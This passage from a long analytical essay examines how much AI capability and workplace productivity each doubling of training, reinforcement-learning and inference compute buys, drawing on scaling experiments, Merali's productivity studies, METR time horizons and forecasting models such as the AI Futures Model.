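In one comparison of 16,000-hour runs, the team's best recipe had a B of about 2. Calculating from that value, doubling compute from the midpoint takes the model from 50% to 80% of its possible gain, and the next two doublings take it to 94% and then 98%. The gain from doubling RL compute therefore depends heavily on how far along the curve a model already is.

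The team tested the curve by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a long run and predicting the rest, up to 100,000. The results followed the prediction closely, as they did for a larger model when the team fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted performance up to 45,000. These are good forecasts, but they extend only 1 and about 1.5 doublings beyond the fitted data, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

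Several choices raised the performance ceiling. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, and a different training objective also helped considerably. Larger batches and longer answers slowed progress at first but led to higher final scores. The larger model had a much higher ceiling and surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

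Other choices mainly affected how quickly a model approached its ceiling. For example, keeping chips from standing idle between training steps made the curve much steeper but hardly changed its ceiling. But the two groups overlap. When the researchers removed components one at a time from their finished recipe, most versions still reached a similar ceiling, including the one with the old training objective.

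The objection that methods matter therefore has some merit. With a B of 2, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes only four times the RL compute (arithmetic), while on Ord's line, raising an AIME score from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much. These are different quantities, so the gap doesn't prove that Ord's slope is wrong, but it does show that applying one team's slope to another's models is risky. A steep curve also reaches its ceiling sooner. Better methods can raise that ceiling, but a forecaster can't assume that someone will find them by a given date.

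It can be hard to tell from an unfinished run whether performance is near a ceiling. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics and code. They fitted both an S-curve and a straight line in log compute to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

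The straight line and the S-curve were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. Afterwards, the run on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that included code levelled off and followed the S-curve better on average. Forecasts for mathematics were more reliable than those for coding and planning. The same mathematics training also changed the performance of Qwen and Google's Gemma in opposite directions on many unrelated tasks. A figure for the return on RL therefore needs to include the subject as well as the unit.

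Cheng and colleagues also found that the gains from RL and from repeated attempts can overlap. After RL, models were typically more likely than the originals to solve a problem on the first try, especially in mathematics, but less likely to solve it at least once in 1,024 tries. On BoxNet, a task the original Qwen model rarely solved, RL raised both rates, from 3.8% to 9.9% for one try and from 34% to 51% for 1,024. Forecasters therefore can't just add separately measured gains from RL and repeated attempts.

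### What more tokens buy

The broadest of these studies on inference is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute. It tested six models, three generations each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5 to GPT-5.4), on five benchmarks. It also reused results on two sets of cybersecurity tasks, which brought the total to 12 models.

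Each attempt could use 5 to 30 million tokens on the main benchmarks, and up to 100 million on one cybersecurity task. When the conversation grew too long, the model replaced earlier parts with a summary. It could also submit more than one answer. In half the runs on the main benchmarks, the researchers told it whether each answer was correct, and in the other half they only acknowledged receipt. Every model made five attempts at each task under each condition.

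The table shows the average gain when the token budget rose from the upper end of what published evaluations typically allow to the study's maximum. The last two columns are calculated on the assumption that scores rose linearly with the logarithm of the budget.

| Benchmark | Token budget | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 | 3.5 |
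| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

Per tenfold increase in tokens, scores on TerminalBench rise at close to the rate on FrontierMath. The gain on TerminalBench looks small because its token budget grew by less than half, and all six models were still improving at the limit. Both rates are imprecise, since the TerminalBench rate is extrapolated from a very short range and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems, with an uncertainty of 11 points either way.

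On o1's chart, each tenfold increase in inference compute added about 30 points on AIME, a rate Ord considers fairly typical of reasoning tests. The gains on all five benchmarks in the table are much smaller. One reason may be that McFadyen and colleagues measured gains beyond the usual budgets, where models have already solved many of the tasks that extra tokens help with. An exchange rate taken from the steep part of the AIME curve would overstate how much more inference helps at these budgets.

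How a model uses its tokens also matters. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models were told whether their answers were right, and 8.3 when they weren't. On HealthBench, a longer single attempt barely helped, but splitting the same total budget among ten attempts raised the chance of at least one success from 50% to 78%. Someone still has to identify the successful attempt, so users may not get the whole benefit.

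Newer models tended to start solving tasks at lower token budgets. A model's starting budget is the one at which it first exceeded 5% success. The rank correlation between release date and starting budget was negative on every benchmark compared, between −0.33 and −0.47. This pattern is weak. With six models and no ties, −0.33 means that the newer model started at a lower budget in only 10 of the 15 possible pairs (arithmetic).

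After that starting point, newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens on some benchmarks but not on others. The rank correlation between this gain and release date was 0.94 on the cybersecurity challenges and 0.60 on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, while Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench showed almost no relationship. These correlations show the direction of the change but don't measure its size.

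Much of the newer models' advantage came from solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. Savings in tokens were less widespread. A test with a small token budget can therefore miss part of the gains from better training. If the budget rises with each new model, the trend also includes gains from using more compute for inference. To estimate how much training improves capability, forecasters should compare models at the same token budget, and preferably repeat the comparison at several different budgets.

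### Why the return can look high for a time

When RL uses a small part of training compute, a developer can increase it greatly while adding little to the total. Suppose a developer uses 99 units of compute for pretraining and 1 for RL, then raises RL compute tenfold three times without changing pretraining. Each tenfold rise adds about three ECI points by Ord's exchange rates. The figures in the table follow from these assumptions.

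| RL compute | Total training compute | Growth of the total | RL share afterwards | Gain in ECI points | Apparent return per doubling of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 100 to 109 | 1.09× | 9% | 3 | 24 points |
| 10 to 100 | 109 to 199 | 1.8× | 50% | 3 | 3.4 points |
| 100 to 1,000 | 199 to 1,099 | 5.5× | 91% | 3 | 1.2 points |

The apparent return falls from 24 points per doubling to 1.2, even though the model responds to RL in the same way throughout. A forecaster who tracked only total training compute would first see a return nine times that of pretraining, and then a steep drop. One who tracked only pretraining compute would see the model improve with no extra compute, and would probably attribute the gain to better algorithms. Either mistake could make the acceleration since 2024 look more lasting than it is.

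Ord concludes that RL alone cannot drive much more progress. He calculates that to get the equivalent of another GPT generation from RL, xAI would have to replace every chip in the data centre that trained Grok 4 with five data centres of the same size, and use five years of the world's electricity.

No developer would scale RL alone like that while more pretraining still improved the model. If the gains from both simply add up, at 2.7 points per doubling for pretraining and 0.9 for RL, the best split gives RL a quarter of training compute, because an extra unit of compute then adds the same gain in either use. If the split stays fixed, each doubling of total training compute adds 3.6 points (all arithmetic).

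The return after the shift depends largely on pretraining. If developers can still improve models with larger pretraining runs, the return could settle at or above its old level, even with Ord's poor slope for RL. If good data has run out and only RL can grow, the return would fall toward 0.9 points. Experiments by Khatri and colleagues complicate both cases because they show that RL curves have ceilings, which a larger model can raise.

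Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute for later training, such as reinforcement learning (RL), can't grow faster than total training compute for long. If RL compute grows tenfold every six months and total training compute grows fivefold a year, RL's share rises twentyfold a year. By arithmetic, a share that started at 1% would reach 25% after about 13 months and 100% after about 18.

In 2026 Ord thought developers could still raise RL compute about tenfold before it equalled pretraining compute, and could afford perhaps another tenfold after that. So he expected a noticeable slowdown only in 2027 or later. He also said that METR's time horizons might keep rising partly because of greater spending on inference. The steady rise of the ECI through June 2026 is therefore not evidence for or against his argument.

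The clearest sign that the one-off shift toward RL was ending would be a levelling-off in RL's share of training compute, but developers rarely publish that figure. Outsiders could instead compare successive models at the same token budgets. If gains at fixed budgets shrank while scores at ever larger budgets kept rising, training would be contributing less and inference more. Progress in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers, should also slow toward the pace of other fields. But if models kept improving as fast at fixed budgets for a year or more after RL's share had levelled off, the shift could not explain the continued pace. Better algorithms or a lasting rise in the return on compute would then be more likely explanations.

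## What does more effective compute buy in practical work?

Benchmarks and task horizons measure how well a model works alone on tasks that are easy to score. Employers care how much sooner or better work gets done, usually with a person involved. The most direct evidence on this comes from two experiments in which Ali Merali of Yale University gave professionals models trained with different amounts of compute and measured the professionals' work.

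### Translators with stronger and weaker models

In the first experiment in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators working from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one short text without help, to measure skill, and then five more. Merali assigned them at random to one of 13 language models or to a control group without AI. Three experienced translators graded the results, and a grade of six or more out of seven earned a bonus.

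Translators took an average of 414 seconds per translation with a model and 601 seconds without one. Among translators who had a model, each tenfold increase in the model's training compute was associated with 12.3% less time per translation, grades 0.25 points higher and 16.1% higher earnings per minute.

The 12.3% is the seconds saved divided by the average time. When Merali fitted the logarithm of time instead, which gives less weight to a few very slow translations, the saving was 8.9% per tenfold increase, which works out to 2.8% per doubling.

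Translators who had been slow on the text they translated unaided saved about 90 seconds (21.1%) per tenfold increase in compute, while fast ones saved about 21 seconds (4.9%). Both percentages appear to be shares of the same overall average time, so the gap is probably smaller relative to each group's own times.

### Consultants, managers and data analysts

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), a later paper with the same main title, reports an experiment with over 500 consultants, managers and data analysts. They worked on tasks that took about 26 minutes on average, such as analysing a product test or revising a financial report. Merali again assigned 13 models at random, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, and kept a control group without AI. Participants earned $15 per task, and another $15 if an expert rated the result at least five out of seven.

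The table gives the results for a tenfold increase in training compute and the equivalent for each doubling. The later study's earnings figures are based on average pay in dollars, including bonuses.

| Outcome | Per tenfold increase | Per doubling (arithmetic) | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translators: time | 12.3% less | 3.9% less | Yes |
| Translators: grade out of 7 | 0.25 higher | 0.08 higher | Yes |
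| Translators: earnings per minute | 16.1% more | 4.6% more | Yes |
| Later study: time | 5.9% less | 1.8% less | No |
| Later study: grade, person with AI | No change | No change | No |
| Later study: earnings per minute | About 10% more | 2.8% more | No |
| Later study: grade, AI alone | 0.51 higher | 0.15 higher | Yes |

These returns are much smaller than the 37% that a doubling adds to the task horizon. If they continued at the same rate, halving task time would take about 18 doublings for the translators and 38 for the other professionals (arithmetic). The second figure is very uncertain, because the 95% interval for a tenfold increase in compute runs from 16% less time to 6% more (arithmetic).

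Merali also compared models by release date and found that each year of progress cut task time by about 8%. Training compute grew about sixfold a year in his sample. He estimates that this growth explains 56% of the improvement and better algorithms explain the other 44%. If that split is exact, we calculate that algorithmic efficiency grew 3.8-fold a year, close to Whitfill and colleagues' figure of 3.5-fold.

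That agreement means little, because the interval for compute is so wide that its share could be anything from nothing to the whole. Merali also counted participants without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so the yearly figure partly reflects the difference between having a model and having none, while the estimate for compute covers only people who had one. He assigned people to models at random, but the larger models may also have been built with better methods, which is the same problem as in pooled benchmark data.

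The benefit of having any model is uncertain too. After adjusting for profession and task, Merali reports 81% higher base earnings per minute. The unadjusted average rose by 50%, from $0.98 to $1.47, while average time fell by only 6%, which could be chance (arithmetic from his appendix). These results can all be correct, because a few people who finish very quickly can greatly raise average earnings per minute.

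His forecast that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% over a decade depends on which figure he starts from. He takes the 81% gain, adds five years of 8% time savings, and multiplies the result by the share of tasks exposed to AI and by labour's share of costs. Repeating the calculation from 50% gives about 14%, and from the 6% saving in time, about 7%.

### Tasks that required action

Merali called a task agentic if it took several steps with outside tools, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Even in these tasks, the models could only exchange text in a chat window, so the participant had to carry out every step.

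Access to a model raised total earnings by $1.58 a minute on analytical tasks and $0.34 on agentic ones. For each year later the model was released, task time fell by 10.7% on analytical tasks and 4.8% on agentic ones. When Merali accounts for participants' backgrounds and abilities, both rates of decline are about 10%.

The return on compute shows no such gap between analytical and agentic tasks. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with 5.4% less time on analytical tasks and 6.5% less on agentic ones, and neither figure is clearly different from zero. The experiment shows that a chatbot helps less when a person must operate the tools, but it doesn't show how much extra compute helps when the model can operate them itself.

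Merali notes in his summary, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, that the study leaves out gains from inference compute. The paper also reports on a narrower range of work than he planned in May 2025, when he registered a study of 16 models and five professions, including software engineers and solicitors.

### Why a doubling can buy less at work

Most surprisingly, people with AI did about equally well on the analytical tasks whichever model they had. They averaged about 4.3 out of seven, compared with 3.5 for people without AI and above six for the strongest models working alone. They improved weak models' drafts and made strong models' drafts worse, even though a grade of five would have doubled their pay.

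Merali suggests that people can improve only work that is slightly better than their own, but acknowledges that his experiment wasn't designed to find the cause. Participants may also have asked the model for only part of the answer, while the models working alone received the whole task. The translators' grades rose with compute, so the flat result doesn't apply to all assisted work.

People can also misjudge how much to rely on an AI model. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model workers who divide limited effort among projects. If workers judge the AI correctly, a larger model lets them spend less effort on each project and finish more of them. If they overrate it, they put too little effort into each project, and over some range of model sizes a larger model lowers total output. If they underrate it, output still rises with model size, but more slowly.

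This result is theoretical, but it fits a METR trial that Qi and Wang cite. In the trial, experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had saved them time.

Some of the gap comes from what benchmarks accept as success. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers, who decide what goes into their projects, reviewed 296 code changes written by five AI models. Nearly all the changes had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests, but the maintainers rejected about half of the passing ones, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their reviews. Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others were poorly written. The models had only one attempt and no feedback, so METR doesn't treat this result as a fixed limit on their ability.

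On average, the share of changes that maintainers would accept was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. That share also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the score, but the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR includes only models that led the field at release.

Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* notes that METR's 50% horizon falls from 50 minutes to 8 when success requires maintainers' approval instead of passing automatic tests. If the horizon under this stricter standard still grows with compute at the usual rate, getting back to 50 minutes works out to about 5.8 more doublings of effective compute. That delays the forecast for practical use, but each doubling still lengthens the horizon by the same factor. If the gap between the two standards widens as compute grows, each doubling also lengthens the horizon by a smaller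 factor under the stricter standard.

Requiring higher reliability also delays practical use, but it has little effect on how much capability each doubling of effective compute adds. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) puts GPT-5's time horizon at 138 minutes for 50% success and 26 minutes for 80%. The essay also warns that real tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, with vaguer instructions, more context to absorb and less clear measures of success.

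However capable a model is, it can speed up only the work it does. Suppose AI can take over half of a job, measured by time. Doubling the speed of that half cuts the job's total time by 25%. A second doubling cuts the new total by 17%, and a third cuts it by another 10%, but the total can never fall below half the original. In preliminary work on the whole economy, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) argues that such "weak links" hold back the growth that automation brings.

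A better model adds little where a weaker one already does the task well. According to Merali's fitted line for translation, a model trained with about 10²³ FLOP would give 55% of the benefit of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the largest model in the study, and one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would give 73%.

### Where a doubling can buy more

The return can jump when a model becomes reliable enough to work without supervision. Suppose a task takes a worker an hour by hand. Giving it to an AI agent takes 3 minutes for instructions and 12 for checking, and if the result is wrong, the worker does the whole task. The average time is then

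15 + 60·(1 − p) minutes

where p is the agent's chance of success. The times are invented, but the doublings in the table come from METR's standard curve for Claude Opus 4.6 and a γ of 0.454.

| Success rate | Doublings since the row above | Worker's average time | Minutes saved per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | – | 45 minutes | – |
| 80% | 7.3 | 27 minutes | 2.5 |
| 90% | 4.3 | 21 minutes | 1.4 |
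| 95% | 4.0 | 18 minutes | 0.8 |
| 99% | 8.7 | 15.6 minutes | 0.3 |

As long as the worker checks everything, each doubling saves less time than the last. But if an employer decides that 99% is good enough to stop checking, the worker's time falls to 3 minutes, and going from 95% to 99% saves 15 minutes instead of 2.4. That threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do, so the same model might work unsupervised on draft summaries long before anyone lets it change a hospital's records.

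Merali's results suggest that on some short, self-contained tasks, models had already passed the point where they do as well alone as people do with AI. His fitted line reaches that point, measured by average grade, at about 5×10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic). With models trained on more compute than that, an employer who handed over the whole task would have got better work and saved most of the worker's time. A forecast based on assisted workers would have missed both gains.

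### A tenfold gain split three ways

In a June 2025 post, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research considers a time when AI systems no longer need people for research. He estimates what developers could then get from a tenfold gain in effective compute through better algorithms. They could run more copies of a model, make each copy faster or make each copy more skilled, and he chooses one plausible mix of the three.

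| Gain | Per tenfold increase | Per doubling (arithmetic) | Per millionfold increase, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | 3× | 1.4× | 1,000× |
| Speed of each copy | 1.25× | 1.07× | 4× |
| Skill, by rank among professionals | 20× | 2.5× | 100 million× |
| Skill, in standard deviations | 1.2 | 0.36 | 7.2 |

The two rows for skill measure the same gain in different ways. A twentyfold improvement in rank would take a software engineer from 2,000th best in the world to 100th. Greenblatt prefers standard deviations within a profession, but thinks rank may work better near the top human level.

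He includes the millionfold increase because it is his median guess for the first year after AI fully automates AI research. He imagines 20,000 copies at the start, each working at 50 times human speed and about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher. A year later there would be 20 million copies, each working at 200 times human speed and with ability about six standard deviations above the best human's.

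Greenblatt calls the post "more speculative and confusing than my typical posts" and stresses the huge error bars on the figure for skill. Part of his evidence comes from exams that people take. GPT-4, with about 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, scored 0.5 standard deviations higher on the SAT and 1.9 higher on AP calculus.

He also finds gains of about one standard deviation on competition programming and mathematics from o1-preview to o1 and from o1 to o3. But the tenfold increase there was only in compute for reinforcement learning, not in total training compute.

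Other comparisons give higher numbers. A standard deviation in brain volume is about 12%, and is associated with about 0.3 standard deviations of IQ. A tenfold increase in volume is about 20 successive 12% increases, which would correspond to six standard deviations of IQ. Greenblatt gives this little weight, partly because ageing and genes can affect both brain size and IQ, but it raises his estimate somewhat. He expects substantially lower returns for current models than for systems that have already automated AI research.

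### Beyond the best humans

Today's benchmarks can't show whether he is right about skill above the human range. A model slightly better than the best expert and one far better would both get nearly full marks on a test with a human answer key. The task horizon has the same limit, because it measures a task's length by how long it took the people who finished it.

Comparisons with the spread of human ability also stop being useful beyond the level of the best living person. In a profession of two million people, someone four standard deviations above the median ranks about 63rd, and someone five above is slightly better than the best person alive. Someone six above would be the best from 500 Earths. After a millionfold gain, an AI researcher would be about 7.4 standard deviations above the median human on Greenblatt's measure by rank (a calculated figure) and about 11 on his other measure.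 The two measures give similar results for ordinary professionals, so we can't use data from that range to choose between them.

The board game Go is an exception, because matches between programs can reveal differences in strength far above human level. Greenblatt thinks the best Go program trainable with 10²⁵ FLOP would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. Scientific research has no such contest, and extra skill might be less useful there. The best AI researchers achieve much more than typical ones, which suggests that extra skill remains valuable at the top of the human range, but returns could fall sharply just beyond it.

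Greenblatt also suggests measuring how long AI systems take to close the gap between a company's median researcher and its best few. If that took two years, five more years at the same pace would cover two and a half more gaps of that size. Forecasters can use this method only once AI systems have closed the gap, and they would have to correct for how much AI had already sped up the research.

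## How do forecasting models use the return per doubling?

To turn a return per doubling into a date, a forecasting model also needs a projection of effective compute and an assumption about whether the return will change. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the return on task horizons stays constant, so the growth of compute determines how fast horizons lengthen. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, expects the return to rise as horizons lengthen. The choice between these assumptions can change a milestone's forecast date by several years.

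### How a constant return ties horizons to compute

In the identity g_Y = γ(g_C + g_A), algorithmic progress g_A is a separate input. Whitfill and colleagues replace it with a standard economic model of how researchers find ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute that developers spend on experiments. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas are to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

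g_A ∝ A^(−β)·E^λ

Taking logarithms and differentiating shows that g_A itself grows at a rate of λg_E − βg_A, where g_E is the growth rate of experimental compute. If algorithms are improving very quickly, the term βg_A dominates and progress slows. If they are improving slowly, progress speeds up. The rate settles where the two terms are equal:

g_A = (λ/β)·g_E

Now suppose that training and experiments each take a fixed share of a developer's research compute, which grows at rate g. Then g_C and g_E both equal g, and the identity becomes

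g_Y = γ(1 + λ/β)·g

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the terms multiplying g are constant, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth. For OpenAI, they cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β. With that estimate and γ at 0.454, we calculate that compute growth of 4.2-fold a year would double the horizon every 6.5 months, close to the original seven-month trend.

Their forecast, however, multiplies future compute growth by the ratio of past horizon growth to past compute growth, so it doesn't use either of those estimates. If γ were lower than 0.454, λ/β would have to be higher to explain the same history, and the forecast would be unchanged. The forecast therefore depends on the return staying constant, but not on its size.

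Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ was constant from 2019 to 2025. This follows if the horizon and compute both grew at constant rates over that period and λ/β didn't change. The inference is weaker now that horizon growth has sped up.

The model rules out a software-only singularity, and it also depends on training and experiments keeping fixed shares of total compute. If training compute grew threefold a year while experimental compute grew 4.2-fold, the formula would overstate horizon growth by about 11%, calculated with training at a tenth of the total.

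The formula also leaves out the time algorithmic progress takes to settle at its new rate. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this adjustment has a half-life of months while compute grows quickly. If λ were 1, the half-life would be about six months at 4.2-fold growth and a year at half that pace (arithmetic). Algorithms would therefore keep improving at close to the old rate for a while after compute growth slowed.

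### What a slowdown from 2028 would delay

To apply the rule, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025, using tax filings and Epoch AI's data. To convert dollars into FLOP, they had to guess what chips OpenAI used, what they cost and how fully they were used. For later years, they used OpenAI's spending forecasts to 2030, as the press reported them in September 2025. After 2030, they assumed growth would stay at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute grows at about the old rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

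| Milestone | Return | Delay from the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| One week, 50% success | Constant | 2 years |
| One month, 50% success | Constant | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month, 80% success | Constant | 7 years |
| One week, 50% success | Falling | 7 years |

The delay is longer at 80% success because models reach that milestone later, so more of the doublings fall in the slow period. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about five times its 80% horizon, a gap of 2.4 doublings. If those doublings account for the three extra years of delay, each takes about 15 months longer, so the horizon doubles roughly every 22 months after the slowdown instead of every seven. This calculation is rough because the delays are in whole years.

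The last row uses the curved fit, in which the return falls as compute grows. Whitfill and colleagues re-estimated λ/β so that it still matched past horizons. Falling returns raise the compute needed for every milestone, so more of that compute has to come after 2028. They therefore treat the constant-return delays as a lower bound if returns fall and an upper bound if returns rise.

Adding human researchers barely softens a slowdown. Research labour has an exponent of about 0.67 in that version, against 0.33 for experimental compute, but OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6-fold a year. If AI systems supplied the labour and made it grow fivefold a year, halving compute growth would leave horizon growth only about 10% below its original rate (arithmetic, starting from 4.2-fold compute growth).

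### How 2026 compares

Time horizons have grown faster than the trend that Whitfill and colleagues extended. In August 2025, GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes on METR's larger suite. If the longest horizon had doubled every seven months from there, it would have reached about 6.5 hours by February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR's standard estimate for that model was about 12 hours, although some of its alternative analyses gave 7 to 8 hours.

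The predicted delay depends heavily on the starting pace. If the horizon doubled every four months from 12 hours, it would reach a working month in about May 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown began, so the slowdown could not delay that milestone. At 80% success, the same pace would take the horizon from about 70 minutes to a working month by mid-2028. Both dates are arithmetic extrapolations, and a working month is far beyond METR's 16-hour limit.

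Expectations about compute have changed too, but not all in the same direction. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (Thomas Kwa, 2026) assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project wrote later in 2026 that he had become more optimistic about AI investment since December.

Whitfill and colleagues note that OpenAI's compute and horizon had grown at nearly the same rate. By their rule, 2.6-fold compute growth a year would mean 2.6-fold horizon growth, which works out to a doubling every 8.7 months. A four-month doubling time is eightfold growth a year. Unless research compute has also been growing about eightfold a year, horizon has not grown in simple proportion to compute in the recent period.

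### Extending the horizon in effective compute

The AI Futures Project released its AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model forecasts when the Automated Coder will arrive, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

The AI Futures Model plots horizons against effective compute instead of release dates. It estimates how much effective compute grew over the period of METR's trend, then extends the trend until it reaches the horizon that an Automated Coder would need. This gives the effective compute required.

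The model then simulates how long a leading developer would take to reach that point. It uses separate forecasts for compute and staff. In the simulation, AI systems speed up the research as they automate more of the coding. Whitfill and colleagues leave out that feedback, so their model is more sensitive to a slowdown in compute.

The required horizon is mostly a matter of judgement. At launch, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, set it at three years of human work, with 80% success. His colleague Eli Lifland set it at 125 years. Few software projects take that long, and Lifland's figure is better understood as a way to require skills that METR's tidy tasks don't test.

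### What a superexponential horizon says about the return

Horizons can grow faster than exponentially in calendar time even with a constant return, if AI systems speed up research so that each doubling of effective compute takes less time than the last. The AI Futures Project makes a different claim, that the horizon is superexponential in effective compute, which means the return itself rises.

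The model expresses this with a "doubling difficulty growth factor", d. Each doubling of the horizon takes d times as many doublings of effective compute as the one before. If d is 1, the return is constant and the horizon follows a power law. If d is below 1, n doublings of the horizon take

(1/γ)·(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)

doublings of effective compute, where γ is the return at the start. As n grows without limit, the total approaches 1/(γ(1 − d)), so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite level of effective compute.

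The table applies the formula to an 80% horizon that starts at one hour, with γ at 0.454. The years assume 3.89 doublings of effective compute a year, as in the first worked example, and no help from AI systems. The values of d are illustrative, and all the results are calculated from these assumptions.

| d | To a one-year horizon | To a 125-year horizon | To an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
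| 1.00 | 24 doublings, 6.2 years | 40 doublings, 10.2 years | Never |
| 0.95 | 19 doublings, 4.9 years | 26 doublings, 6.8 years | 44 doublings, 11.3 years |
| 0.90 | 15 doublings, 3.9 years | 19 doublings, 4.8 years | 22 doublings, 5.7 years |

With a constant return, raising the required horizon from one year to 125 years adds four years to the forecast. At a d of 0.90, it adds less than one year, because the return has risen to about 1.4 horizon doublings per doubling of effective compute by the time the horizon reaches a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland can therefore disagree widely about the required horizon and still be only a few years apart on the date.

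The main argument for a rising return is that if some future AI does better than people on tasks of every length, its horizon is infinite, which a power law can never reach. The developers also expect later doublings to need fewer new skills. Someone who can manage a month-long project may already have most of the skills to manage a four-month one, whereas going from a day to a week could require planning skills that short tasks don't.

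In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, one of the developers pointed to a simple model of the first argument. As a reader restated it, people and AI systems both do better work the longer they spend on a task. The AI starts with a lead, but people improve faster with extra time and eventually overtake it. The crossing point is the horizon:

horizon = (AI's initial lead) / (human rate of improvement − AI's rate)

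Suppose the AI starts ten points ahead and people gain one point an hour. If the AI gains 0.5 points an hour, people catch up after 20 hours. If it gains 0.9 points an hour, they catch up after 100 hours, and at 0.99 points, after 1,000 hours. If it gains one point an hour, they never catch up. Each equal increase in the AI's rate therefore lengthens the horizon by more than the last.

There is much less evidence that the return is rising in existing AI models. The only direct measurements, from Llama and Qwen, show it falling slightly. Horizon growth has sped up since 2024, but in December 2025 Kokotajlo himself was inclined to attribute this to the rapid increase in reinforcement learning, partly because progress on other benchmarks had sped up too.

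### Does the curve come from the definition of the horizon?

The reader who restated the simple model was not convinced that it led to an infinite horizon. An engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career writing software does ten years of it. An AI that could reliably complete ten-year tasks would surpass any individual, so a superhuman coder needs only a long, finite horizon, which ordinary exponential growth can reach. The reader also doubted the model's straight lines, because AI performance tends to rise with the logarithm of inference compute and then level off.

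This objection refutes the claim that the trend has to reach infinity before coding is automated. The return per doubling could still rise for other reasons, such as the shrinking list of missing skills.

A different objection is that a steeper curve may not justify forecasting earlier automation. Suppose that a model needs a certain amount of effective compute to replace a company's programmers. If horizons rise more steeply than expected, models will reach any given horizon sooner, but replacing the programmers may still take the same amount of effective compute. The steepness could come from measuring ability in human hours, because that measure grows without limit as an AI approaches human performance on long tasks.

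One of the model's developers replied that a very long horizon would be direct evidence that an AI can replace programmers. That is reasonable if the required horizon is known. But informed guesses range from one to 125 years, which makes it hard to choose the curve and the required horizon separately. Kokotajlo partly accepts this. He has said that switching to a plain exponential would change how he interprets horizon lengths, which might also change the horizon he requires.

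Whether the AI Futures Model has a constant or rising return to compute can depend on the unit. According to the AI Futures Project, each tenfold increase in training compute adds a constant number of points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but the return in horizon doublings can still rise. If both are right, the number of ECI points per horizon doubling should fall below the five that Epoch AI found at the index's launch. That would be a useful test, but it requires reliable horizon measurements for stronger models.

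### How far the dates move

With Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, the AI Futures Model predicted that the Automated Coder would arrive in 2029. When he switched to a plain exponential and changed nothing else, the date moved to 2034. A plain exponential with the faster four-month doubling time gave 2030, so the faster present trend offset most of the delay caused by removing the rising return. METR's note found that changing the difficulty factor alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

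*AI 2027* put full automation of coding in 2027. The new model then lengthened its developers' timelines, but AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened them again, reversing part of that change.

| | Kokotajlo before | Kokotajlo after | Lifland before | Lifland after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current horizon doubling time | 5.5 months | 4 months | 5.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Median date for the Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |

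Kokotajlo also lowered his required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By simple arithmetic, if the horizon starts at 70 minutes and grows exponentially, shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to four brings a three-year horizon forward by about 18 months. Lowering the requirement to one year brings the date forward by about another six months. Most of the effect would therefore come from the measured trend, and less from the judgement about what coders need.

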